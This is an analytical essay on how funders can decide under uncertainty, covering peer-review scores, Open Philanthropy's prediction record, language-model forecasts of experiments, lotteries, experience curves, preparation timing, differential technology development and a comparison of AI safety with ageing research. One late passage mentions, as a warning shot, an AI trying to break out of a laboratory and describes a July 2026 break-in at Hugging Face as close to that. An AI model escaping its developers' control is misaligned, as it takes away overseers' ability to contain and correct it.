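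Fang and colleagues also set a strict test, treating a score as distinctive only if its grants received significantly more citations than those at every worse score, including the next one. Only scores of 2 or better passed. Grants with neighbouring scores differ by about ten citations on average, so failing this test doesn't show that scores from 3 to 20 contain no information. Fang and colleagues rightly point out, though, that the NIH sometimes funds applications with poor scores late in the year and cuts their budgets, which could make the scores look more accurate than they are.

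Neither analysis can show what the rejected applications would have produced. An Australian study of health research funding suggests that panels may be better at spotting bad proposals than at ranking good ones. The researchers estimated how often each of 2,705 applications would have been funded if the random differences between panel members' scores had been different. About 61% would never have been funded, 9% would always have been funded, and 29% would have been funded only some of the time, depending on chance. Of the 620 applications that were funded, 59% were in this last group.

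### One funder's record

Open Philanthropy asks its staff to attach predictions to the grants they recommend, such as a 70% chance that a charity will have staff in two more European countries by a certain date. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto 2022) reported the results up to March 2022. Staff had made 2,850 predictions and scored 743 as true or false. About half of those came true. The average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.217, which is 13% better than the 0.25 earned by always answering 50%.

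In a set of slides, *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?* (2022), Prieto splits the score into three parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + base-rate uncertainty = 0.004 − 0.037 + 0.250 = 0.217

The miscalibration of 0.004 is very small, which means the staff's probabilities mostly matched how often the predicted events happened. Resolution measures how well predictions separate events that happen from events that don't. The staff's resolution was 0.037, which is low compared with the best possible value here of 0.25, so they could not often tell which grants would meet their milestones. Prieto suggests that better resolution would take more research, since staff typically spend seconds or minutes on each prediction.

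Staff were well calibrated except in their most confident predictions. Slightly more than half of the events to which they gave more than a 90% chance came true. There were only eight such predictions, but if each had a 95% chance of coming true, the chance of three or more failing would be less than 1%.

Prieto lists other weaknesses in the record. The person who made a prediction usually also scored it, and may have read vague wording generously. Another 487 predictions were overdue for scoring and may differ from the scored ones. Forecasts for more distant dates were about as accurate as short-range ones, but staff may have avoided distant questions that looked too hard.

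Most importantly for a funder, many of the predictions concern hiring, publishing or renewing a grant, which can all go well in a project that discovers nothing. Prieto's slides make a similar point, that an event's probability has nothing to do with its importance. A funder could therefore be well calibrated about milestones and still overlook the most important grant.

### Forecasts by language models

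Language models can read a research plan and predict the result before anyone runs the study. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, tested this with economics experiments whose plans researchers had registered in advance. She used only papers that came out after each model's training data ended, so that the models would not have seen the results. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, this left 862 results from 21 papers.

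Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations, where one standard deviation is roughly how much people typically differ on the outcome in question. Its average squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for predicting no effect every time and 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other papers. The root-mean-square error, which gives more weight to large misses, was about 0.15, while the effects themselves were typically about 0.20. Astra's forecasts are much better than these simple baselines, but they can't replace an experiment when the exact size of an effect matters. The test was also small, and a few of its 21 papers account for much of the error.

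The models' 80% ranges also contained the actual result about 80% of the time, and their forecasts were less accurate for the effects with the widest ranges. Vivalt concludes that if a model can already forecast a study's results this well, the study may not have taught anyone much, and economists could attempt more ambitious ones.

*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) tested predictions that could all be checked by running the experiments. Three language models proposed 288 changes to programs for eight machine-learning tasks, and five models then predicted how each change would affect the program's score. The best predictor, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, explained 49% of the variation in outcomes across the 269 usable ideas and got the direction right 82% of the time. If the outcomes followed a bell curve, the idea it ranked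 highest would give about 70% of the gain from the best one. The direction was probably easier to guess than in real research, because the experimenters had asked for half of the changes to make the score worse. The share of variation explained also ranged from 94% on one task to 39% on another.

A sensible forecaster who is unsure should underestimate large changes, and Bansal and colleagues found that the models did so. Even Opus 5.5 typically predicted about 1.2 when the actual change was 2 units. A funder, though, needs to know how large a change to expect when the model predicts a given size. Bansal and colleagues' figures imply that changes were on average about 80% as large as Opus 5.5 predicted (0.49 ÷ 0.61), and Vivalt's corresponding figure for Astra is 86%. The predictions were therefore slightly too large in both tests. A funder who picks the project with the highest forecast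 should discount it further, because the highest of several uncertain forecasts is likely to be an overestimate (the optimiser's curse).

Forecasts in the natural sciences are much worse. *SciPredict* (2026) found that models predicted the outcomes of experiments correctly 14% to 26% of the time, and human experts about 20%. The models were right about 20% of the time however confident they were. The experts were right about 5% of the time on experiments they considered unpredictable and about 80% on those they considered most predictable. So the experts knew much better which of their forecasts to trust, and a funder could use that knowledge. The tests predate the newest models, and their questions differ from Vivalt's, so the gap between the fields may be smaller than it appears.

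Some researchers ask models to simulate an experiment's participants instead of forecasting its result. Simulated answers can be lifelike and still give the wrong treatment effect, according to *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026), which used data from 59,508 people in 62 countries. Tuning the models to sound more lifelike sometimes made the estimated effects less accurate.

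Two studies asked language models to score grant applications directly. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) used Swedish medical fellowship applications from 1994. The best rank correlation between a model's scores and the experts' was 0.33, a little over half the correlation between two reviewers. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, 2026) compared six models with reviewers on 2,267 recent British applications. Thelwall judged the agreement too weak for models to replace the final panel but possibly good enough for them to help weed out the weakest proposals. Both studies used fairly small, freely available models. Both also measured only agreement with reviewers, whose scores reveal little about individual grants, so even a model that agreed with them perfectly would not be a good forecaster.

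### When a few grants produce most of the benefit

Research results are very uneven. The median grant in Li and Agha's data led to 116 citations, but the average was 291 because a few grants led to thousands. If benefits to society are as uneven as citations, the total benefit from a funder's grants depends mostly on whether they include a few exceptional projects.

In 2016, Holden Karnofsky set out a policy for Open Philanthropy that he called hits-based giving. If the expected value was high enough, he was willing to fund work that was more than 90% likely to fail. One of his examples was the heiress Katharine McCormick, who paid for much of the research behind the contraceptive pill. He argued that a funder looking for hits should not insist on strong evidence or on agreement among experts, because projects with those advantages usually find money elsewhere.

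The main difficulty with funding long shots is checking whether the funder picks them well. Suppose 1% of a good funder's grants are hits, compared with 0.1% of a poor funder's. After 20 grants, the good funder has an 82% chance of having no hits and the poor funder has a 98% chance, so a funder can learn almost nothing about her own judgement from 20 failures. After 300 grants, the chances are 5% and 74%, which is a useful difference, but few funders make 300 similar grants and wait twenty years to see the results.

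Small chances are also easy to overestimate, and hits-based giving lets funders excuse any failure. McCormick is an example chosen in hindsight, like the quotations in lists of failed predictions, and donors whose money led nowhere are rarely mentioned. These objections don't show that the policy is wrong, since a few large successes can still outweigh many failures. But they are a reason for funders to write down intermediate predictions, which can be proved wrong within a few years.

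### Long funding that forgives failure

In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two but thought the third, changing chosen genes in mammalian cells, was almost certain to fail, and advised him to drop it. He put most of the money into it anyway. When the grant came up for renewal in 1984, the reviewers wrote that they were glad he had ignored them, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for the work. He later said his NIH funding would have ended if he hadn't had good results in time.

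In *Incentives and Creativity* (2009), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso tested whether more patient funding leads to more work like this. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American charity, pays selected biologists for about five years at a time and usually renews the award at least once. It chooses people instead of projects, so the biologists can change direction, and it judges them leniently at the first review. The typical NIH grant at the time lasted three to five years and paid for a specific project.

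The researchers compared 73 scientists whom the Institute appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes, most of whom relied on NIH funding. Since the Institute picks unusually successful people, the researchers dropped scientists in either group who had no good match in the other, which left 69 appointees and 348 prize winners. They then gave more weight to prize winners who resembled the appointees and compared how each group's output changed over time.

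| Outcome | Effect of the Institute's funding |
|---|---|
| All papers | 39% more |
| Papers among the most-cited 5% | 55% more |
| Papers among the most-cited 1% | 97% more |
| Papers cited less than the scientist's worst earlier paper | 35% more |

Azoulay and colleagues see the rise in flops as a sign that the scientists took more risks. But the scientists also published 39% more papers, so the share that flopped hardly changed. This comparison is rough because the two figures come from different methods. The evidence for more hits is much stronger than for a higher failure rate. The scientists also moved to newer topics, and their output pulled ahead only four or five years after the appointment, when a three-year grant would have ended.

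The effect could come from things other than patience. The Institute's scientists had more money, and they did not publish more papers per dollar than scientists on NIH grants. The committee may also have chosen people who were about to do better work, and matching on past papers can't rule that out. The result also doesn't show that a government could extend the scheme to thousands of ordinary laboratories. When the appointees applied to the NIH, its panels gave them worse scores than they gave the prize winners. That may mean the panels disliked exploratory work, or that scientists with secure funding put less effort into their applications.

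### Lotteries among good proposals

If reviewers can pick out the good applications but can hardly rank them, funders could stop ranking them. Fang and colleagues suggested that the NIH identify the best 20% of applications and then choose among them at random or according to its priorities. Fang and Casadevall make the case at more length in *Research Funding*. New Zealand's Health Research Council already used a lottery for its Explorer Grants. A lottery saves reviewers' time. It also lets researchers measure what a grant achieves, because the winners and losers differ only by chance.

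A lottery among the top 20% of applications would discard whatever information their scores contain. If the NIH can fund half of them, funding in order of score gives an average percentile score of about 5, and a lottery gives about 10. By Li and Agha's estimates, the lottery would lead to about 8% fewer citations and about 12% fewer papers in the most-cited 0.1%. Because a small share of papers accounts for much of the value of research, losing 12% of the best ones is a large loss. Panels would also still have to read every application to find the top fifth.

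A better design would fund the few applications with outstanding scores directly and choose among the rest by lottery, since both analyses found the scores most informative at the very top. The Swiss National Science Foundation has a similar system, but it draws lots only when a panel can't separate applications close to the funding line. A lottery doesn't help ideas that reviewers reject outright, and Capecchi's third project, submitted on its own, would probably never have reached the draw.

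### Research without a fixed objective

In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015), the AI researchers Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman argue that setting an ambitious objective often makes it harder to reach, because the steps that lead there don't look like the goal. The makers of the first vacuum tubes, for example, were not trying to build computers.

Stanley and Lehman's best-known evidence is a simulation in which programs that steer a robot through a maze evolve over many generations. When they kept the programs that ended closest to the exit, the robots got stuck in dead ends near it, and 3 of 40 runs solved the hard maze. When they kept the programs that did something no earlier program had done, 39 of 40 runs succeeded. They conclude that funders should support work that experts find interesting, and sometimes proposals that divide reviewers, instead of asking how each project contributes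 to a distant goal.

The maze had an outer wall, so a robot that kept doing new things would eventually reach every part of it, including the exit. When the researchers opened the wall, searching for novelty rarely worked either. Research has no such boundary, so a funder could pay for interesting work forever without getting a malaria vaccine. Funders would also have to rely on the same experts whose judgement is in doubt to decide what is interesting.

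The history of technology supports Stanley and Lehman's argument against ambitious objectives in some cases but not others. The silicon solar cell grew out of a cracked sample that nobody had made for that purpose. But the protein-folding contest scored teams against one fixed target for decades, and AlphaFold 2 reached it. Stanley and Lehman accept that objectives work for modest aims, when people can already see the steps. The moon landing was an ambitious goal, but engineers knew the relevant physics. Whether people have that kind of knowledge is probably a better test of whether an objective will work than how ambitious it is. Stanley and Lehman's advice is more convincing when nobody knows the steps, as with cancer in 1971.

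### When spending makes a technology better

If funders can't tell which projects will succeed, spreading the money seems sensible as long as funding a project doesn't change how good it is. But funding can improve technologies that follow an experience curve, so concentrating the money can be the better choice for them.

Way, Lafond and colleagues (2017), in *Wright meets Markowitz*, combined the experience curve with the standard theory of financial investment, in which people hold many assets to reduce risk. They imagined a buyer who needs a fixed amount of something, such as energy, from two technologies that do the same job. The cost of each technology follows

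new unit cost = old unit cost × (*Z* ÷ (*Z* + *q*))^α × random shock

where *Z* is the amount produced so far, *q* is the amount the buyer orders and α sets how fast costs fall. The buyer minimises the expected total cost plus a penalty for uncertainty, and the more risk-averse she is, the larger the penalty.

Suppose both technologies cost 1 per unit, people have made 100 units of each, and the buyer needs 200 more. With α = 0.5, a technology's unit cost falls by 29% each time its cumulative production doubles. For the table, suppose also that the shocks to the two technologies are unrelated and have a standard deviation of 0.5 in log cost.

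| Plan | Expected total cost | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| All from one technology, with learning | 131 | 70 |
| Half from each, with learning | 160 | 60 |
| All from one technology, no learning | 227 | 121 |
| Half from each, no learning | 227 | 85 |

If the technologies don't get cheaper with experience, splitting the order between them costs nothing extra and reduces the risk, as spreading money across several shares does. If they do get cheaper with experience, splitting raises the expected cost by more than a fifth, because each technology is produced less and so its cost falls less. In that case, a buyer who doesn't mind risk should put the whole order into one technology, and only a fairly cautious buyer should split it.

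Concentrating an order on one technology helps less when the technologies are mature. If people had already made 10,000 units of each, it would cut the expected cost by only about 0.5%, and spreading the order would be sensible for almost anyone. Spreading is also better when learning is slow, demand is small, or the buyer is very averse to risk.

Way and colleagues also found that when two technologies are nearly equal, a small change in one estimated learning rate can move the best choice from almost all of one to almost all of the other. Funders estimate learning rates from short, noisy records, so they could easily concentrate on the wrong technology. In another example, an established technology costs half as much as a newcomer and has 100 times the total production. Switching to the newcomer saves money only if future demand is at least 20 times the newcomer's total production so far.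 A buyer who heavily discounts savings decades away should stay with the established technology.

The model has only two technologies, treats them as perfect substitutes and mostly assumes that their shocks are unrelated. It also assumes that production causes costs to fall, but in the wartime evidence production accounts for only about half of the decline. Its advice suits solar panels or batteries better than early research, where one grant rarely makes the next one predictably cheaper. More spending also won't make an ineffective drug candidate work in people.

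## When should work begin if the date of a technology is uncertain?

Some work helps only if people finish it before a technology arrives, such as training inspectors for a new kind of reactor or writing rules for a new kind of drug. The less certain the arrival date is, the riskier it can be for funders to wait for a clearer forecast before funding this work.

### Two technologies with the same median date

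Suppose that preparing for a technology takes 10 years, and that forecasters expect each of two technologies to arrive in 20 years, as a median. They are much surer about one of them. In both cases the waiting time follows a lognormal distribution, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve. The chance of arrival within *t* years is

chance = Φ(ln(*t*/20) ÷ σ)

where σ is the standard deviation of the bell curve and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a point. With a narrow spread (σ = 0.2), there is an 80% chance that the technology arrives between about 15 and 26 years from now. With a wide spread (σ = 0.8), the same range runs from about 7 to 56 years. The table shows how likely the technology is to arrive before the preparation is complete.

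| Preparation starts | Narrow spread | Wide spread |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.03% | 19% |
| In 1 year | 0.1% | 23% |
| In 5 years | 7.5% | 36% |
| In 10 years | 50% | 50% |

With the narrow spread of possible arrival dates, people can safely wait a few years before starting work. With the wide spread, they may already be too late, and each year of delay makes that noticeably more likely.

The 19% slightly overstates the case for starting now. If half-finished preparation is useless, people who start today will also be too late for a technology that arrives within ten years. Starting today instead of next year helps only if it arrives in the eleventh year. The chance of that is about 3.4% with the wide spread and 0.1% with the narrow one. Suppose waiting a year saves 3% of the cost of preparing, because the money earns interest. With the wide spread, starting now is better than waiting a year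 if being unprepared would do damage worth more than about 0.9 times the cost of preparing. With the narrow spread, the damage would have to be worth more than about 26 times that cost.

The wide spread also leaves a 19% chance that the technology takes more than 40 years. By then the trained people may have retired, and the rules may describe machines that nobody builds. If preparations finished in year 10 stay useful for 30 years, starting now helps 61% of the time with the wide spread and almost always with the narrow one. Early work is more urgent when the date is uncertain, but also more likely to be wasted. Funders can reduce the waste by starting with the cheap parts that can't be sped up and paying for the rest later, which preserves the option to stop early.

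Waiting may not make the date much clearer either. If the technology hasn't arrived after ten years, a forecaster with the wide spread and no other evidence will put the median 14 years away, and she will still put it 14 years away if the technology hasn't arrived after 20. With the narrow spread, the median after 20 years would be only three years away.

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* (2026) that experts disagree too much for anyone to hold a narrow forecast of when transformative AI will arrive. He loosely defines it as AI that could take over the world if its aims were wrong and that doubles the speed of scientific progress. His own median is 2038, with an 80% range of 3 to 100 years away. He warns officials against picking whichever plausible date suits them. He also warns against waiting for the uncertainty to clear, because he expects that to happen only when it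 is too late for anything but crude measures.

Slow projects can still be worth starting when the date of a technology is uncertain. Ord thinks a book needs about five years to be written, published and noticed, and gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving in that time. That chance lowers the expected value of a book about AI by roughly 20%. He adds that people's best option is often several times better than their next best, so losing a fifth of its value need not change their choice. For options that take five to ten years to pay off, he guesses that the best one would remain the best about half the time.

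### Collingridge's dilemma

Starting early helps only if people know what to do. *The social control of technology* (Collingridge, 1980) describes a dilemma that arises even when the date is known. People can change a technology fairly easily while it is new, but they can't yet foresee its effects on society. By the time they see the effects, so many people and companies depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One of the book's examples is a British royal commission on motor cars in the 1900s, which worried most about the dust cars raised on untarred roads. Before people understood smog and congestion, they had built suburbs where residents needed a car.

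Collingridge advised people to keep the ability to change a technology after it has spread, rather than rely on better prediction. They could do this by making decisions that they can reverse, correct cheaply and combine with other options. He blamed inflexibility on entrenched interests, competition, long lead times and large scale.

Flexibility usually costs more at the start. Suppose a government can build a water system for 100 that would cost another 200 to replace, or a modular one for 110 that would cost 20 to replace. The modular system is cheaper on average if the chance of replacement is above about 6% (10 ÷ 180). The government can make this choice without knowing what might go wrong.

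Genus and Stirling (2018) say in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that researchers cite the dilemma much more often than they discuss this answer. They review Collingridge's work in light of newer concerns about accountability and public engagement, which matter because somebody must still judge whether a reversible decision was a mistake. Early control may also be harder than the dilemma implies. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, points out that control takes technical skill, administrative capacity, legal authority and political support. A government may have none of these when a technology is new, because few voters have heard of it and no agency is responsible for it.

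A more serious problem is that Collingridge's method relies on people noticing a mistake and surviving it. This works for most technologies, including cars, but would fail for any whose first bad accident could be permanent. People would want protection from those technologies in place beforehand.

### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

In a 2002 paper on threats to human survival, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones. Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues developed the idea in 2022 under the name differential technology development. They described three kinds of technology worth advancing: defences against a danger, such as a vaccine that works against many viruses; features that make a dangerous technology safer, such as a reactor's ability to shut itself down; and safer substitutes, such as solar panels that replace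 coal.

This approach depends on the order in which technologies arrive, which can be much easier to predict than their dates. Suppose a dangerous technology and a protective one both have median arrival dates 20 years away, so each has an even chance of coming first. A funder then pays to make the protective technology's median date earlier.

| Uncertainty about the dates | Chance that protection comes first if its median falls to 15 years | If it falls to 10 years |
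|---|---|---|
| Narrow (σ = 0.2), unrelated | 85% | 99% |
| Wide (σ = 0.8), unrelated | 60% | 73% |
| Wide (σ = 0.8), mostly shared | 85% | 99% |

In the last row, both dates depend mostly on a shared factor, such as the general pace of biotechnology, and each technology has only a small uncertainty of its own (σ = 0.2). Nobody knows whether the two will arrive in 8 years or 50, but the funder can be nearly as sure of their order as if she knew the dates well. If the dates are unrelated, wide uncertainty makes her money much less effective.

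The funder also has to predict a technology's effects, which is hard to do early on, as Collingridge's dilemma describes. Researchers who wanted safer AI helped develop the method of training models on people's judgements of their answers. The same method made ChatGPT pleasant enough to use that it set off a commercial race. Work on dangerous viruses can similarly help both vaccine makers and anyone who wants a weapon. Funding also has to be able to speed up the protective technology, which is far from certain in a field like ageing research.

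Sandbrink and colleagues accept that their principle requires people to identify important technologies in advance and influence their timing, and they conclude that both are sometimes possible. They also point out that the principle can work late. Governments began to subsidise solar and wind power long after coal had become entrenched, when they had good evidence of its harm and needed little foresight. Such substitutes partly resolve Collingridge's dilemma, because people can abandon an entrenched technology more easily if something else does the same job.

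Slowing a dangerous technology is harder than funding a protective one, because a single funder can pay for a vaccine but can't stop its rivals from developing a weapon.

### Which work to do early

Even for a single danger, some kinds of work are worth more early and others later. Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) explains why for risks that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. People see distant threats poorly, which Ord calls nearsightedness, so specific research done decades ahead may address the wrong danger or the wrong version of it, or repeat what others would have done anyway. The history of AI since then supports him, because anyone who designed safety measures for the AI of 2014 would have known nothing about today's language models, whose underlying design Google researchers published in 2017.

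Other kinds of work gain from an early start. It is better to find out early that a field is heading the wrong way, and people use new skills for longer if they learn them sooner. Recruiting can compound because new members recruit others, and Ord thought an early hour of it might produce a hundred hours of later work. Some research has to be done in sequence, though he was least sure how much this mattered.

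His rough guess was that specific research done immediately could be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, while work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much. He therefore recommended about a decade of building the field, followed by more direct research. This advice relied on surveys that put human-level AI around 2040 to 2050, and would have been poor if AI had been five years away.

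Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, asked what follows if AI might come much sooner than expected. He compared safety work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years with work aimed at AI arriving in 20 to 70 years. If returns to work are logarithmic, an extra hour is worth less the more hours other people will put in, and others have more time to work if AI arrives late. His formula multiplies three ratios, whose values researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute guessed.

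| Ratio | Median guess | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of early arrival ÷ chance of late arrival | 0.22 | 0.17 to 1.7 |
| Relevance of today's work to early arrival ÷ its relevance to late arrival | 1.5 | 0.5 to 3 |
| Total work done before a late arrival ÷ total done before an early one | 10 | 1.4 to 30 |

The median guesses give 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so an extra hour of work on early arrival is worth about three times as much as one on late arrival, although early arrival is much less likely. The formula assumes that work today doesn't affect how much work others do later. Cotton-Barratt also tried assuming that work attracts more work and both efforts grow exponentially. Under that assumption, work for a late arrival is about 1.5 times as valuable as work for an early one.

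Cotton-Barratt concluded that the two kinds of work are of broadly similar value, that funders may be neglecting early arrival, and that work for a late arrival should aim mainly to attract more people. His guesses are too uncertain to support much more than that, since multiplying the lowest ones in the table gives about 0.1 and multiplying the highest gives about 150. They are also dated. Anyone who shares Ord's median of 2038 now thinks AI is more likely to arrive within 20 years than in the 50 years after that. With a first ratio of 1 and the other guesses unchanged, both of Cotton-Barratt's calculations favour preparing for early arrival, by factors of 15 and 3.

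Saving money for later also has risks that these formulas leave out. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, which argues that funders should probably be spending more now, named the FTX Foundation as a crucial source of money. FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange behind the foundation, went bankrupt in November 2022.

Cotton-Barratt suspected that fear of embarrassment also keeps people from preparing for scenarios in which a technology arrives early. If something has a 1% chance of happening soon, people who spend 20 years preparing for it will look foolish 99 times out of 100, even if they were right to prepare. The opposite mistake is to sound too sure. Ord worries that if 2027 passes quietly, people who took the scenario *AI 2027* for a firm prediction will dismiss its authors and everyone associated with them.

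### Will there be a warning?

People could avoid much of this difficulty if they could count on a clear sign that general AI was near. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, argued in *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (2017) that they can't. He began with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but only 10% did when two actors in the room pretended not to care. Yudkowsky attributes this to a fear of looking frightened, and argues that a fire alarm works mainly by making it socially acceptable to leave.

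Yudkowsky predicted that no event short of general AI itself would do the same for AI. The people with the most advanced knowledge drive progress, so the problem looks harder to everybody else than it does to them. Experts also judge how far off general AI is by how hard the work feels with their current tools, which soon improve. At one conference, after a panel had agreed that general AI was far off, he asked for the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, only two people answered.

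A reader of Yudkowsky's essay offered a simpler reason why the technology might arrive without warning. Someone who rolls a 20-sided die until it shows a 1 correctly expects to need 20 more rolls, even just before the 1 comes up. The wide forecast above behaves much like this, since its median stays 14 years away for decades. But AI developers can watch test scores rise, while the die roller sees no partial progress, so forecasters should do somewhat better than she does.

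Grace (2021) disputed the comparison. In a filmed version of the smoke experiment, people sitting with unconcerned actors stayed in the room even though an alarm rang. She argued that concern usually builds gradually, as evidence accumulates and a few people risk embarrassment. Scientists and governments acted on the ozone hole and on early genetic engineering without any single moment of agreement. She also pointed out that people build fire alarms, and decide in advance how much smoke should set one off and what everyone should do, when being cautious doesn't look like panic. One of Yudkowsky's readers suggested that people obey alarms because schools drilled them to.

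Later events support parts of both views. The explainer *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* suggests that a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad could have been an alarm if people had agreed beforehand that general AI would soon follow. AI systems have since performed at gold-medal level, and researchers still disagree about whether general AI is already here or needs another breakthrough. So far, Yudkowsky has been right that no agreed sign would appear.

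He was less right that people would be too embarrassed to act. The explainer distinguishes alarms from warning shots, such as an AI trying to break out of a laboratory. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was close to that example, and the pauses at OpenAI and calls for slower development that followed look more like the gradual build-up Grace described. But the break-in showed what existing agents might do, not how soon general AI will come.

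A warning also has to come early enough for the work that depends on it. A company can pause the training of an AI model within days, so it can wait for a warning sign, preferably one it has chosen in advance. Educating a generation of specialists or setting up a capable regulator takes many years. A drug against ageing would leave time for such work, since it would spend about nine years in trials before anyone could sell it. AI leaves much less time, since the public was using ChatGPT within a year of its model finishing training.

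## Does predictability settle the choice between AI and ageing research?

Donors who want to prevent as many deaths as possible sometimes have to choose between ageing research and AI safety, the work of keeping advanced AI from causing disasters. The two are hard to compare because a forecast about one changes the expected value of funding the other. If advanced AI will soon cure ageing, paying for ageing research today achieves much less.

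### The case for ageing research

Ageing kills more people than anything else. Aubrey de Grey estimated in 2007 that about 150,000 people died every day, roughly 100,000 of them from age-related causes. That is about 36.5 million age-related deaths a year. He put the share at 85% to 90% of deaths in industrialised countries.

Some supporters of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of helping others, use this figure to compare ageing research with mosquito nets. A common estimate is that nets prevent one death from malaria for about $5,500. If a treatment ended age-related deaths everywhere, having it one second earlier would save about one person, so $5,500 given to ageing research would do as much good as nets if it brought the treatment forward by a second. At that rate, about $173 billion would have to bring it forward by a year. These supporters find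 that easy to believe, since $173 billion is more than three times what the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) spends on all of medicine in a year.

The conclusion depends almost entirely on that belief, and nobody has evidence for it. More money doesn't always speed up a field whose researchers don't yet know what to do, as the American campaign against cancer showed in the 1970s. The calculation also assumes that everyone in the world gets the treatment at once. But supporters don't claim that success is foreseeable. The Dublin Longevity Declaration, a 2023 appeal signed by dozens of researchers, accepts that nobody can say for certain whether people will learn to extend life radically. It asks for very large sums anyway, because animal experiments suggest that ageing can be changed.

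*Realigning for Impact* (2026), a white paper from the American advocacy group Alliance for Longevity Initiatives, proposes a formula for scoring research fields in the NIH budget. Disease burden counts for 50% of a field's score, its influence on many diseases for 30%, and the chance that more money will produce usable treatments within 10 to 15 years for 20%. The group concludes that ageing biology should get 3% to 5% of the budget. But because the formula adds the three parts together, a field with no chance of success could still earn 80% of the points, even though its expected value would be zero.

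### The case for putting AI safety first

Coefficient Giving, the largest charitable funder of AI safety, has been increasing its grants quickly. One reason it gives in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) is that transformative AI may arrive within a few years. The head of the programme is uncertain about this, but thinks most of the work would be worth doing even if transformative AI took much longer.

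Others use the same forecast to argue against ageing research. A project that takes 30 years to produce results is worth little if AI transforms medicine, or causes a catastrophe, in 15. Also, if AI goes well, it will probably help to cure ageing, but a cure for ageing would do little to make a badly designed AI safe.

There are good reasons to doubt that this settles the choice. Superforecasters and many AI researchers still expect human-level AI in the 2040s, and an AI that could do all of a biologist's thinking would still have to wait for clinical trials. Nobody can reliably measure how much a piece of safety research lowers the risk, so its chance of success is at least as uncertain as an ageing drug's. Extra money may also do less good than it used to. Coefficient Giving says its staff's time now limits its work more than money does.

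### Could progress on ageing reduce the pressure to rush AI?

A third position treats ageing research as a way of making AI safer. It starts from the fact that people die while they wait for safer AI. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts the toll at 170,000 deaths a day from all causes. He asks when it would be best to launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, if only the interests of people alive today count.

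In his simplest model, people have 40 years left to live on average. Superintelligence either goes well and cuts everyone's risk of dying to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years, or goes badly and kills everyone immediately. Launching it now raises average life expectancy as long as the risk of disaster is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. The other rows of the table apply the same formula to people who already live longer because of better medicine.

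| Average years left without superintelligence | Risk of disaster below which launching raises life expectancy |
|---|---|
| 40 (today) | 97% |
| 60 | 96% |
| 400 (death rates 90% lower) | 71% |
| 1,400 (ageing effectively cured) | 0% |

An ageing treatment that added 20 years would hardly change the answer, but one that nearly cured ageing would remove most of the reason to take the gamble.

In Bostrom's more detailed models, AI also gets safer while people wait, and the best waits are shorter than the simple model might suggest. If death rates fall to those of 20-year-olds when AI is ready to launch, and people value each future year 3% less than the one before, the best pause gets longer, but not dramatically. This is because most of the safety gains come in the first year or so of studying the finished system. If people value each future year only 1.5% less, the best pause can be much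 longer when the initial risk is high.

He also points out that the treatment doesn't have to exist yet. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, they could wait 50 years for safer AI, with as many deaths as in 9.5 years at today's rates (5 years at the full rate and 45 at a tenth of it). In this argument a forecast is useful even before it comes true, but a wrong one could do great harm, because if the treatment never came, people would die at today's rates for all 50 years.

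Bostrom doubts that ageing medicine will arrive in time, because trials are slow. He thinks timely treatments are more plausible if general AI is still decades away.

Critics object to the whole approach. In *Full speed ahead*, the statistician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as mostly an argument for rushing and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* complained that the calculation leaves out nearly all the moral and practical problems and that people will quote it in favour of acceleration anyway. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse considering only existing people, and that he was studying one part of a more plausible view. In his models, the best policy is often to develop AI quickly and then pause before its full release, rather than rush throughout.

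A looser version of the third position is that some AI developers may be hurrying because they hope AI will save them from dying of old age, and politicians may tolerate the risk for the same reason. A cure for ageing would give them less reason to hurry. This might be true of some people, but nobody knows how many. A cure would also extend the careers of both safety researchers and the people building dangerous AI. It could therefore raise or lower AI risk, and it would probably come too late to matter if general AI is less than 20 years away.

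### How much money each field gets

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), compiled by the charitable funding platform Manifund, lists 13 funders whose expected grants for 2026 total about $1.85 billion, compared with about $570 million in 2025. Both totals are rough, because some funders give money to each other and several of the 2026 figures are only targets. They also exclude AI companies' spending on their own safety teams.

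| Field | What the figure covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 13 grantmakers, 2025 | About $570 million |
| AI safety | The same grantmakers, expected for 2026 | About $1.85 billion |
| Ageing | US government's Division of Aging Biology, per year | $346 million |
| Ageing | Private investment in longevity companies, 2025 | About $5.7 billion |

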